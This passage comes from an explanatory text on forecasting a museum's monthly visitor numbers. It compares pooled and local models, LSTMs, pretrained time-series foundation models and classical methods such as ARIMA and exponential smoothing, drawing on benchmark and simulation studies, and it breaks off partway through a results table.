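Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average training error and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new data, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There are $K$ series with $N$ effectively independent observations each, $M$ is the number of different functions the method could have chosen, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For local models, $M$ is the product of the number of choices for each series, so if the forecaster picks one of three models for each of the 100 museums, there are $3^{100}$ possible combinations. For a global model, $M$ doesn't depend on the number of museums.

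If local and global models fit the training data equally well, they have the same bound when the global model has as many parameters as all the local models together. Fitting a third-order autoregression to each of the 100 museums takes 400 parameters in total. One LSTM with 8 units, shared across the museums, has only 329 weights, but the same network trained on a single museum would have almost four weights per window. Counting only lags, the 100 autoregressions would allow a shared model with 300 lags, which is more than the length of each series. The forecaster could use the remaining parameters for nonlinear features, or split the museums into a few groups with one model each.

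The bound is more useful for ranking methods than for estimating errors. With each parameter stored as a 64-bit number and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap between training error and error on new data could be as large as 0.96 for the 100 local autoregressions and 0.36 for the shared one with 36 lags. The largest possible error is 1, so the first figure is almost uninformative. The calculation also assumes that the rows are independent, which is not true of museums in one city. If a transport strike empties all 100 in the same month, the network learns about as much from it as it would from one museum.

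The experiments support the argument better than the bound does. On 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, a shared linear model with 25 lags beat every local method that Montero-Manso and Hyndman tried, including automatic ARIMA, which needed about 1,600 parameters for the whole set. Although the shared model received no information about the seasons, its error fell by almost 30% between 12 and 13 lags, when it became able to compare a month with the same month a year earlier. On the 23,000 yearly M4 series, a shared model with 24 parameters achieved a MASE that would have placed second in that competition. But Montero-Manso and Hyndman plotted the test error for every possible number of lags, and a forecaster has to choose the number without knowing the test error.

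Pooling did not always beat local methods. On the monthly M3 series, the shared linear model was much less accurate than the local methods, and a shared MLP only matched them. When all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, were pooled and the models were limited to 12 lags, the local methods won. The shared network overtook them only after it received extra inputs describing each series, such as its frequency. Splitting the monthly M4 series into ten random groups and fitting a linear model to each beat fitting one linear model to all of them. Because the groups were random, similarity can't explain that gain. The single linear model was apparently too simple for so many series.

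### One LSTM for 531 rivers

Kratzert and colleagues tested pooling with LSTMs on daily river flow in 531 US basins. They compared the separately tuned LSTMs described earlier, each trained on about nine years of data from one basin, with a single LSTM trained on all the basins, about 1.7 million days in total. They averaged ten seeds in both cases. They scored the forecasts by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

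The pooled LSTM scored better over the ten test years. It also followed the rise and fall of the rivers and matched their variability more closely, while the error in average flow hardly changed. The pooled model was much larger, but its size was part of the test, since its 256 units would be far too many for a single basin.

Traditional hydrology models showed the opposite pattern. Kratzert and colleagues took published results for 489 of the basins from two models that compute flow from fixed equations, and both were more accurate when calibrated to one basin at a time than to many at once. A likely reason is that these models already contain the general behaviour of a river, so the data only have to adjust them to a place, while an LSTM has to learn the general behaviour as well. Different groups ran the single-basin and regional versions, so the gap may have other causes too, but earlier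 hydrology studies found the same pattern.

They then split the 531 basins at random into 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 groups and trained one LSTM per group. The typical score kept rising with group size up to the full 531, so more basins would probably have helped. LSTMs trained on similar basins, in the same region or with similar climate, soil and terrain, did better than those trained on random groups of the same size, but worse than one trained on all 531. For a museum, data from ten similar museums is probably more useful than data from ten arbitrary ones, but adding the arbitrary ones may help further.

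Pooling also raised the highest flow that the network could forecast. The final layer of such an LSTM multiplies each hidden value $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$. Every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so no forecast can exceed

$$\hat y_{\max} = b + \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose the museum's counts average 50 thousand with a standard deviation of 10 thousand, and the forecaster has standardised them. If a 4-unit LSTM has output weights of 0.9, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.1, its forecasts can't exceed 2.3 standard deviations above the average, or 73 thousand visitors. If an exhibition brings in 80 thousand, this network can't forecast it, whatever its inputs.

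In the river data, 6,346 observed flows in the test years were above the ceiling of their basin's own LSTM, and only 10 were above the ceiling of the pooled LSTM. The 6,346 flows make up about 0.3% of test days, but they are the floods people most want to forecast. Training on rivers with larger floods increases the output weights, which raises the ceiling. A high ceiling doesn't make the forecasts right, though, and neither kind of LSTM captured every extreme flow, even in the training years.

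In some basins, an LSTM trained on a smaller group of basins did significantly better than the pooled model across the ten seeds, although each way of grouping did worse than the pooled model in more basins than it did better. Despite extensive attempts, Kratzert and colleagues could not predict from a basin's characteristics which model would do best there. The exceptions weaken the "never" in their title, but they don't help a forecaster who must choose a model beforehand.

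Kratzert and colleagues also surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that trained LSTMs to forecast river flow from rainfall, taking the top 50 search results for each year. They found that 122 used data from single basins, although public data for hundreds of basins were available. Many papers add something to the network and report an improvement, but Kratzert and colleagues point out that a badly trained model is easy to beat. The same concern applies to any paper that compares a new design with an LSTM trained on one short series.

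The journal reviewed Kratzert and colleagues' paper in public and accepted it in July 2024, after revisions and a further round of review. A later study by Hosseini and colleagues, which cites the paper, reports that combining LSTMs optimised for individual catchments improves regional modelling of rivers in the Basque Country. Forecasters may therefore gain by using single-catchment and regional models together.

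The evidence applies only partly to museums. Rivers everywhere respond to rain in broadly similar ways, so the network can learn that response from any of them. Museums also share some patterns, such as school holidays and a summer peak, but much of what affects their visitor numbers is particular to each museum. The next section covers a simulation of how alike the series have to be.

### The network that won the M4 competition

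Slawek Smyl's winning entry in the 2018 M4 competition divided the work between local and global parts. Each series had its own exponential smoothing equations for the level and the seasonal pattern. An LSTM-based network, with weights shared across many series, forecast what remained after the program had divided each value by its level and seasonal factor. For a series with level $\ell_t$ and seasonal factors $s$, the forecast was

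$$\hat y_{t+k} = \ell_t \cdot s_{t+k} \cdot \exp(\text{network output}_k)$$

If the museum's level is 50 thousand, the May factor is 1.1 and the network returns 0.02, the forecast for May is 50 × 1.1 × e^0.02 = 56.1 thousand. Each monthly series had about 14 parameters of its own (two smoothing weights and twelve starting seasonal factors), which were trained together with the shared weights. The smoothing equations estimate the seasonal pattern, so the network doesn't have to learn from a few cycles that May is busy. It uses what it learned from thousands of series to estimate the trend, which is hard to estimate from a single short series.

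The design still performs well eight years later. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) rescored the leading M4 entries on 1,000 of the monthly series. It used the competition's own measure, which averages sMAPE and MASE relative to the Naive 2 forecast, so lower is better and Naive 2 scores 1. Smyl's winning hybrid scored 0.848, automatic ARIMA 0.891 and automatic exponential smoothing 0.900. The 2018 runner-up, a weighted combination of simple methods, did slightly better than the hybrid on this sample, at 0.831. A pretrained network that Google released in August 2026 scored 0.862. The sampled series have a median of 281 months of training data, nearly three times the museum's record.

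### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

Pretraining is pooling on a much larger scale. A company or university trains one network on a collection of series from many fields and publishes the weights. In zero-shot use, the forecaster gives the network the history of a new series, and the network returns forecasts without changing its weights. The museum's 100 months are then input rather than training data, so the forecaster doesn't have to tune anything on 12 validation months.

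Google's TimesFM-3, one of the newest pretrained models, is a Transformer with about 330 million weights. Its developers trained it on more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series. It rescales the history and splits it into patches of 32 steps. The museum's record fills three patches and four months of another, and the software masks the remaining 28 positions. The model returns nine quantiles for each future month. The median is the forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles give an 80% interval.

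Some pretrained models are based on the LSTM. TiRex (2025) has 35 million weights and uses a variant called the sLSTM. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), the sLSTM's gates use an exponential function, which can exceed 1, in place of the usual $\sigma$. Many pretrained models forecast one patch, add it to the input and forecast the next, so errors build up as in any recursive forecast. TiRex treats the future patches as missing values and fills them in without using its own forecasts as input.

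Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) introduce its successor in *TiRex-2*. The group includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. The model uses 38.4 million weights for a single series and 44.1 million more when the forecaster supplies several series or extra inputs. Its recurrent state lets it take in new data without rereading the history, which matters for a sensor with a million readings but hardly at all for a short series like a museum's.

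Chronos-2, from Amazon, has 120 million weights and is a Transformer. TabPFN-TS takes a network pretrained on ordinary tables and turns forecasting into a table problem, with simple features describing each time step. Podest and colleagues compare all of these on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. The skill score is roughly the percentage by which a model's error falls below the seasonal naive forecast's, here measured by MASE:

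| Model | All 100 tasks | 18 tasks with inputs known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 43.2 |
| TiRex-2 | 33.7 | 39.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
| TiRex | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | 29.8 | 37.7 |

The last column covers tasks where some facts about the future are known, such as holidays or planned promotions. TimesFM-2.5 and the first TiRex do not use that information here, and they fall well behind. If the museum has a calendar of coming exhibitions, a model's ability to use it may matter more than any other difference between these models.

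GIFT-Eval, the other widely used benchmark, covers many fields and sampling frequencies. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reproduces results in which each of three zero-shot models had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline listed. These errors are averaged over many kinds of data, so they are a weak guide to how the models would perform on a single series with 100 values.

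### Scores on short series

Ebrahim and colleagues tested short series directly. They took the official test period of the 1,000 M4 series and gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 months before it. The table shows the average MASE over an 18-month forecast:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
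| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 months of data, the recurrent TiRex had an error 9% lower than exponential smoothing and 6% lower than the average of three classical methods. With 96 months, which is close to the museum's record, the best pretrained model had an error 6% lower than exponential smoothing but only 1% lower than the classical average. That average takes very little compute, so it is a fairer comparison than any single classical method. Some pretraining collections may also have included these series.

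To rule that out, they generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes, with 24 to 200 values each, and forecast 12 steps ahead. TimesFM-3 beat the best classical method in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. It was also consistent, with an error never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in a given combination, while ARIMA's error reached 2.22 times and exponential smoothing's 3.50 times.

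The classical methods did worst on 24 months of seasonal data, because the automatic software almost never fits a seasonal model to two cycles and so ignored the season. On data generated by an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. A forecaster who also runs the seasonal naive forecast is already protected from this. ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 by 21 to 24% on series with four or more cycles of a slowly changing seasonal pattern, and the museum has eight cycles.

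Pretrained networks probably do well when data are scarce because they don't have to choose a model structure for each new series. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave ARIMA the true number of lags and error terms, and left only the coefficients to estimate, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations. Choosing that structure from the data had made ARIMA 10 to 14% less accurate on the shortest non-seasonal series.

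Neither the truncated M4 test nor the simulations include an LSTM trained from scratch on one series, so it can only be compared with pretrained models indirectly. In the 2018 comparison by Makridakis and colleagues, the LSTM's MASE was 53% higher than ARIMA's on monthly series of about the museum's length. Pretrained models now match or slightly beat ARIMA on such series. The 2018 LSTM was poorly set up, and a careful one would close some of the gap, but it would have to close all of it to match a model that needs no training.

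### When more of the museum's own data changes the answer

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, tested how much training data classical methods need to catch up with zero-shot foundation models. On 30 datasets, they trained a naive method, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost on 2% to 100% of the training data. On 16 datasets, the best of six zero-shot models beat all four methods at every size. On six, a classical method was ahead with 5% of the data or less. On the other eight, the classical methods needed 20% or more to catch up.

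They tried to predict the outcome from features such as series length and seasonal strength, but a classifier did worse than always guessing the most common result. They do recommend a zero-shot model when there are fewer than 700 training values and at least slight seasonality, and the museum meets both conditions. But this rule is weaker than it sounds. On six of the ten datasets that met these conditions, the classical methods had too little data to be fitted at all when less than 20% of the history was available. With the full history, classical methods overtook the pretrained models on four of the ten.

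Their setup also favours the pretrained models at small training sizes. Every model received the whole history as input at forecast time, and only the classical models' training data was reduced. A museum with two years of records could give either kind of model only those two years. For collections of many series, they averaged up to 200 series into one, which smooths out much of the noise that makes a real museum hard to forecast. They tested Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama, which are older than the models in the previous tables.

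### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on the forecaster's own data. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The cheaper method, LoRA, freezes them and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices, so that a matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a matrix with 512 rows and 512 columns and a correction of rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 8,192 weights together, compared with 262,144 in $W$. This is a great saving for a large dataset. The museum would still have 93 new weights per window for one matrix, and a network has many such matrices.

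Jerome and Simon found that LoRA rarely helped and raised the error on short series by up to 52%. Full fine-tuning was even less stable. Their procedure may explain part of the damage, because they trained for at least 50 steps however short the series was, used one learning rate for every dataset, and never used the middle fifth of the data to decide when to stop. Stopping early and returning to the original weights when validation error rises should do less harm. With 12 validation months, though, a forecaster will often be unable to tell whether fine-tuning has helped.

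Fine-tuning makes more sense after pooling data from many series. Kratzert and colleagues recommend training on as many rivers as possible before adapting the model to one of them, though they did not test the adaptation. With records from 100 museums, the forecaster could fine-tune a pretrained model on 8,800 windows instead of 88 and hold out whole museums to check the result.

### Overlap between pretraining and test data

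Pretraining collections and benchmarks draw on the same public archives, so a pretrained model may score well on a benchmark because it trained on the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training collection. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes an energy study in which Chronos had an sMAPE of 4.9, against 8.1 for the best ordinary network, but Chronos's pretraining collection included the study's data. In another comparison, where some datasets had leaked into pretraining, the best pretrained model's advantage on the remaining datasets was between 0.3% and 14%.

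TiRex-2 gives a cleaner measurement of the effect of this overlap because it was trained both with and without GIFT-Eval's training data. Its MASE on the benchmark was 0.697 without that data and 0.678 with it, which is 2.7% lower. Neither version trained on the test portion. Chronos-2, which also trained on the earlier portions, scored 0.698, about the same as TiRex-2 without the data and about 3% worse than TiRex-2 with it. The effect is therefore about as large as the differences between leading models, and far smaller than their lead over the seasonal naive forecast.

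Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much a model gains from training on the exact test values. They found 299 stretches of daily rainfall, each 576 days long, that match the published Chronos training files value for value. They compared these with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that are not in the files. Four versions of Chronos forecast the gauges in their training data slightly worse than the nearby gauges. Five models from other families whose training collections do not list those gauges also forecast them slightly worse, so these gauges were harder to forecast.

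After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that any advantage from overlap was at most 5.7% of the models' training loss. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more. The 5.7% limit is lower because the measured difference was in the opposite direction, and it depends on the adjustment for difficulty being adequate.

They then planted copies of series in a training set and counted how many times a model had to train on a copy before it forecast that series noticeably better. The smaller of two Chronos models needed about 20 exposures. They estimate that Chronos originally trained on each day of a rainfall record only about once, which would explain why the overlap had so little effect. Two versions of TimesFM needed about 10 exposures, and they also improved on a series after training on close copies or blends of it. TimesFM's published training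 schedule goes through its collection several times, so the Chronos result doesn't show that overlap would have little effect on TimesFM.

A museum's private counts are very unlikely to be in any model's pretraining data, but related series may be. Suppose the museum's 100 months run from January 2018 to April 2026, so the rolling-origin test starts in January 2023. TimesFM-3 trained on Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, which could reflect a surge of tourism in the museum's city during the first 11 of the 40 test months. Chronos-2 appeared in October 2025, so unless its developers document an earlier cut-off, only the last six months are certainly new to it. The forecaster should report those months separately, although six months are too few to show which model is better.

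Ebrahim and colleagues ran such a test on 101 monthly US economic series, forecasting January 2025 to June 2026 from the 20 years before. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE at 0.540, compared with 0.556 for both TiRex and the average of classical methods, and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the test covers only one 18-month period, in which the series share many of the same shocks. The ranking still differs from the M4 results, where the pretrained models were level or ahead.

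### Series unlike the pretraining collection

The kind of data may explain part of that contrast. Economic series wander and follow recent policy, and TimesFM-3 sometimes extended a recent movement much too far, as it did with short-term interest rates after the 2024 cuts. Jerome and Simon found the same weakness in older models. On average across their US economic series, a classical method trained on 21 months already beat the best pretrained model. Classical methods also did better early on for exchange rates and wind power.

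Pretrained models also failed on a simulated series that grew quickly and then levelled off, as visits to a new museum might. When the series had already flattened near 200, all three models that Ebrahim and colleagues ran four years ahead forecast a decline. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last month. Its MASE over those 48 months was 8.4, against 1.1 for the seasonal naive forecast. A forecaster could not find out why by inspecting 330 million weights, and would have had no warning from the first 12 months.

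On simulated demand for rarely sold items, where about 70% of the values were zero, the pretrained models had a lower MASE than the classical methods, but forecasting zero for every month gave an even lower MASE. The quantile forecasts were about as good as using the quantiles of the past values.

Testing a pretrained model on the museum's record takes an afternoon, since the forecaster only has to run it at each of the ten origins from the earlier test plan and compare it with the same baselines. If it beats them, the forecaster can next test the average of its forecasts and those from exponential smoothing and ARIMA, because the three models probably make different errors. The forecaster should check a model's licence before adopting it. TimesFM-3's weights are free only for non-commercial use, which may exclude a museum that wants the forecasts for its shop.

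## When the LSTM wins: series length, type of pattern and forecast horizon

The museum's LSTM has extra weights to estimate, which raises its error on new data. It can offset this only by capturing something that the simpler models miss.

### How long a series has to be

The earlier regression formula gives a rough break-even length. Suppose a linear model with $p_1$ parameters misses a pattern worth a fraction $b$ of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and a flexible model with $p_2$ effective parameters captures it. Their expected squared errors on new data are

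$$\sigma^2\left(1+b+\frac{p_1}{n}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p_2}{n}\right),\qquad\text{which are equal at}\quad n=\frac{p_2-p_1}{b}$$

Suppose the linear model has 4 parameters and the LSTM has 29, the rough figure worked out earlier for the 2018 comparison. If the pattern that the linear model misses is worth 5% of the noise variance, the two models break even at 500 windows. If it is worth 1%, the break-even point is 2,500 windows. With the museum's 88 windows, the pattern would have to be worth at least 28% for the LSTM to break even. If the series is purely linear, $b$ is zero and the LSTM never catches up, however long the record is.

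In 2019, Cerqueira and colleagues looked for such a crossover in real data. They took 90 series from fields such as economics, physics and healthcare, and cut each to 1,000 points. They trained five statistical and five machine-learning methods on the first 18 points, forecast the 19th, then added that point to the training data and repeated the process to the end of the series. At each training size, they ranked the ten methods by MASE on every series and averaged the ranks to get a learning curve for each method.

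The statistical methods ranked better on small training sets, and the machine-learning methods overtook them on larger ones. The line at 144 points on the plot marks the length of the longest series in the 2018 comparison and is not an estimate of where the curves cross. The series also have different frequencies, so 144 points can mean twelve years of monthly data or less than five months of daily data.

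The margins were small. Over all training sizes, the best machine-learning method, a rule-based regression, had an average rank of 5.11 and ARIMA had 5.26, while the mean rank across ten methods is always 5.5. Ranks also don't measure the size of a win, so a method that leads by 0.1% on most series outranks one that leads by 20% on the rest.

Cerqueira and colleagues point out that their study contains no neural network. Its machine-learning group is a random forest, a Gaussian process, a spline method, the rule-based regression and a penalised linear regression on the last ten values. The study is therefore good evidence that flexible models need more data, but only indirect evidence about LSTMs. An LSTM usually has more to estimate than these methods, so it probably needs a longer series to overtake simpler models.

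*The Long Short-Term Memory Algorithm and the Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average Approach* (Ratuszny, 2025) compares forecasting models, including LSTMs, on data close in size to the museum's. It forecasts six quarterly indicators from surveys of Polish construction firms, each with 108 values from 1998 to 2024. A grid search chose LSTMs with 50 to 100 units, and even a 50-unit layer with one input has 10,400 weights. The paper also tests a hybrid, in which an LSTM forecasts what ARIMA leaves unexplained, and a multivariate LSTM that also receives economic growth and indicators for industry, trade and households.

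Averaging the mean absolute errors over the six indicators and three rolling test windows gives these results:

| Model | Average error | Beat ARIMA in |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 15.0 | |
| ARIMA and LSTM hybrid | 15.1 | 6 of 18 cases |
| LSTM | 20.5 | 4 of 18 cases |
| Multivariate LSTM | 21.4 | 2 of 18 cases |

The LSTM's average error was 37% higher than ARIMA's. The hybrid did worse than ARIMA in twelve of the eighteen cases, though Ratuszny credits it with slight improvements. Ratuszny also varied the network's depth, dropout and other settings on one indicator. The LSTM's error ranged from 8.17 to 11.24, while the hybrid's stayed between 7.21 and 7.23, so the network inside the hybrid evidently contributed almost nothing.

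### Linear and non-linear patterns

In a real series, nobody knows how much non-linear pattern there is to find. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, got around this by simulating data from five known processes:

| Process | How the next value arises | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | A weighted sum of the last three values, plus noise | Yes |
| Seasonal AR | A fraction of the value one year earlier, plus noise | Yes |
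| Logistic map | A curve that rises and then falls with the last value, plus noise | No |
| SETAR | One of several autoregressions, depending on whether a past value has crossed a threshold, plus noise | No |
| Mackey-Glass | A curved function of an older value, added to a fraction of the latest one, with no noise | No |

A linear model can fail on the logistic map even when each value determines the next exactly. Without noise, the map's formula is $y_t = r\,y_{t-1}(1-y_{t-1})$. With $r = 4$, a value of 0.2 leads to 0.64, 0.5 leads to 1, and 0.8 leads to 0.64 again. No straight line fits this rise and fall, and the correlation between neighbouring values is zero, so a linear regression on the last value would show no relationship.

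SETAR series are more like the data a museum might produce. If the museum introduces timed tickets whenever a month gets too crowded, visits may follow one rule below the crowding threshold and another above it.

Hewamalage and colleagues arranged the data in four ways. The first was a single series of 1,800 to 6,000 points, depending on the process. The second had the same total number of points split into 100 series of 18 to 60 points. The third and fourth had 100 series of 180 to 600 points, with the same coefficients for every series in one and different coefficients for each series in the other. They simulated 1,000 datasets per arrangement for the first three processes in the table, but only 100 for SETAR and Mackey-Glass to save computing time. They also varied the series lengths for the first three processes, starting from 18 points for AR(3).

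They automatically tuned their RNN, a stack of LSTM layers, and took the median forecast of ten seeds. The next table compares its sMAPE with that of the best linear model, either an autoregression fitted to each series or a pooled regression with one set of weights for all series. A plus sign means the LSTM had the larger error.

| Process | One long series | 100 short series | 100 longer series | 100 longer series, different coefficients |
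|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | +3% | +2% | +1% | +5% |
| Seasonal AR | +3% | 0% | +6% | +4% |
| Logistic map | −2% | −8% | −8% | 0% |
| SETAR | +11% | −3% | −3% | −3% |
| Mackey-Glass | −53% | −79% | −85% | −38% |

On the two linear processes, the LSTM never beat the best linear model, which agrees with the break-even formula. It was still 3% behind on a single AR(3) series with 1,800 points, equivalent to 150 years of monthly data. On the non-linear processes it usually won, and by a very large margin on Mackey-Glass. Unlike a museum's visitor numbers, Mackey-Glass has no random noise, so a better model could remove almost all of the linear model's error.

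The LSTM was rarely the best non-linear model either. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, beat it in eight of the twelve non-linear cases, including all three with a single long series. It was also much faster. On 100 SETAR series with 240 points each, the LSTM took three hours and LightGBM took ten seconds, while the LSTM's error was 0.5% lower. The pooled regression took less than half a second.

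Oddly, the LSTM did worse on one SETAR series of 6,000 points than on the same amount of data in 100 pieces. It had the highest error of all the models on the single series (23.4) and the lowest on the pieces (20.6). This may be because the network read each series as one sequence, so the single series gave it few separate examples per pass through the data. If so, cutting the record into windows, as the museum does, would avoid part of the problem.

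These simulations give the linear models an advantage, because the researchers used the right kind of model for the linear processes, while a real forecaster has to choose the lags from the data. But knowing the true model doesn't always help on a short series. With 18 points of an AR(3) process, an autoregression with two lags had an error of 18.8, against 19.5 for the correct three-lag model and 32.9 for a ten-lag model. In the 2026 classification experiment described earlier, a method with the right structure also beat an LSTM on data from a noisy random walk.

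### How alike pooled series have to be

The same simulations show how differences between the pooled museums would affect accuracy. They used 100 series of 180 points from AR(3) processes. When all the series had the same coefficients, the pooled regression had an error of 21.07 and the separate autoregressions 21.17, so sharing the weights reduced the error by 0.5%. When each series had its own coefficients, the pooled regression had an error of 21.72 and the separate autoregressions 19.93, so sharing the weights increased the error by 9%.

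Training one model on all the series helps more when the series are very short. When the series had 18 points each and the same coefficients, the pooled regression's error was 6% lower than that of the best separate autoregression. Even when the coefficients differed, the LSTM and the pooled regression beat the separate ten-lag autoregressions at the shortest lengths.

When the series had different coefficients, the pooled LSTM scored 20.88, between the separate autoregressions and the pooled regression. A non-linear model can respond differently to different histories, so it partly adapts to each series. The pooled LSTM also did better with ten lags than with three, consistent with the earlier point that pooled models tend to need longer windows.

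Hewamalage and colleagues also gave the models a label for the group each series came from. On a mixture of four versions of the logistic map, the label cut the LSTM's error from 38.3 to 36.7, making the LSTM the most accurate model in that test, but it didn't improve the pooled regression. A linear model can only use the label to raise or lower its forecasts by a constant for each group, whereas a non-linear model can use it to change how it responds to past values. If the museum pools its record with those of zoos and castles, the forecaster should therefore include the type of attraction as an input.

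### Outside driving variables

Visitor numbers may depend on factors such as rain, school holidays and advertising. An LSTM can take these as inputs, and the pooled river LSTM described earlier did well using weather data, but a regression can take them too.

Nie, Kumar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 515 river basins around the world in *Rethinking deep learning*. (They are a different group from the Nie and colleagues who studied hospital records.) They estimated each basin's monthly water storage, meaning all the water in its soil, ground, rivers, lakes and snow. They used two versions of the data, one simulated by a land-surface model and the other corrected with satellite observations. The corrected version includes more of the effects of human activity, such as falling groundwater where farmers pump it for irrigation.

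The regression used 48 columns for the last twelve months of rain, temperature, leaf area and soil moisture, eleven for the time of year and one for a straight-line trend. The researchers fitted it separately to each basin. They trained one LSTM on all the basins together, along with a Temporal Fusion Transformer, which combines LSTM layers with a Transformer's attention mechanism.

In the test years, 2016 to 2020, the separate regressions were significantly better than the LSTM on every measure except average bias in the simulated version. They also performed best in the corrected version. The Transformer was usually second, the LSTM third and a single regression for all basins last. The coefficients of the separate regressions varied widely between basins, so no single set of weights suited them all. Sharing weights had the same disadvantage in the AR(3) simulations.

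The regressions also beat random forests and, in most comparisons, boosted trees fitted to each basin. The trees did worst where the test years differed most from the training years. A tree forecasts by averaging training values, so it can't forecast storage below the lowest value in its training data, whereas a trend line can.

The regressions did not overfit badly, although each had 61 parameters, including the constant, and about 145 windows. By the earlier formula for new inputs, this many parameters would add about 73% of $\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error. But $\sigma^2$ must be small when the inputs nearly determine the storage, as they do in a simulation driven by the same weather, so the added error is small too. The museum's counts are much noisier, so a regression with 61 parameters would do worse there.

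### More rows from the same ten years

Nie and colleagues then checked whether the networks lacked data by switching the water storage inputs from monthly to daily values, which raised the number of training points from 55,620 to 375,435. They used a 30-day average as the target because a single day's storage is noisy. The separate regressions still performed better, but the LSTM came closer on the simulated version, where the difference in correlation was no longer significant.

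The researchers conclude that the amount of training data is not the main limit. The experiment only partly supports this, because both training sets cover the same 515 basins and the same ten years. The daily set has 729 windows per basin and the monthly set has 108, but neither contains more than ten yearly cycles. If a museum replaced its monthly totals with daily ones, it would have about 3,000 rows instead of 100, but they would still cover only eight Augusts.

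Other things probably held the LSTM back more:

- The LSTM trained on the years up to 2012 and used 2013 to 2015 for validation, while the regressions trained on all the years up to 2015. In a basin where groundwater is falling, the three most recent years matter a lot.
- The regressions had a trend column. The LSTM's listed inputs include no date or time index, so it had no direct way to continue a trend. In the 201 basins with significant falling trends, removing the time index from the Transformer raised its typical error from 49 to 60.
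- According to the paper, the researchers standardised the fixed features of each basin, such as its slope and soil type, separately for each basin. Taken literally, this turns every fixed feature into zero, and the network can't use them to tell one basin from another.
- No input recorded how much water people pumped out. All the models did worse on the satellite-corrected version, which suggests that part of the error came from missing information.

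The study also did not use past water storage as an input, partly because the satellite measurements arrive about three months late. Storage changes slowly, so repeating the last available measurement as the forecast might have been hard to beat.

In the Polish construction survey, too, outside variables didn't improve the LSTM's forecasts overall. The multivariate LSTM had a lower validation loss than the ordinary LSTM on all six indicators, but a slightly higher average error in the rolling tests. The validation loss was for forecasts one quarter ahead, which need only the latest known values of the other indicators. A year-ahead forecast also needs their future values, which aren't known yet.

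### Memory beyond the baseline's lags

The simulations show how much an LSTM can gain from the unfair comparison described earlier, in which its input reaches back further than the linear model's. On a single long series from the seasonal process, these were the errors:

| Model | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Autoregression with 3 lags | 8.86 |
| LSTM with a 12-step input window | 4.91 |
| Autoregression with 12 lags | 4.77 |
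| Seasonal autoregression with one lag, a year back | 4.75 |

The first two rows alone show the LSTM cutting the error by 45%, but the whole advantage disappears when the autoregression is given nine more lags. On series of 24 points, however, the autoregression with 12 lags scored 7.69, while the seasonal autoregression scored 4.90, the same as an LSTM trained on 100 such series. On short records, the simplest way to add memory is to include only the lag that matters.

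The LSTM's memory should help more when the useful lag varies. For example, museum visits might depend on how long ago the main exhibition last changed, with gaps between changes ranging from five to twenty months. A regression on raw past values has no column for this, though the forecaster can add one for months since the last change. Similarly, snow and groundwater in a basin carry the effects of weather from many months earlier.

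The water storage study found little sign that the LSTM used such memory. Lengthening its input from 6 to 18 months didn't significantly improve its results across basins, and the latest months influenced its output most, even with the longest input. The regressions got worse at 18 months, probably because the extra months raised the number of parameters to 85.

### How far ahead the forecast goes

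The most useful evidence on forecast horizons comes from a re-run of the 2018 comparison, in which an LSTM trained separately on each series had done badly. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, used the same 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition but trained each network on all of them together. The closest to the museum's LSTM was DeepAR, an RNN with either LSTM or GRU layers. They also tested a plain feed-forward network, a Transformer and WaveNet, a convolutional network first built to generate audio. They trained 50 copies of each and took the median forecast. The table gives sMAPE for forecasts up to 18 months ahead:

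| Method | Month 1 | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 2 | 10.65 | 10.75 | 12.38 | 15.01 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.24 | 9.09 | 10.68 | 13.72 |
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA combined | 7.91 | 8.93 | 10.31 | 13.66 |
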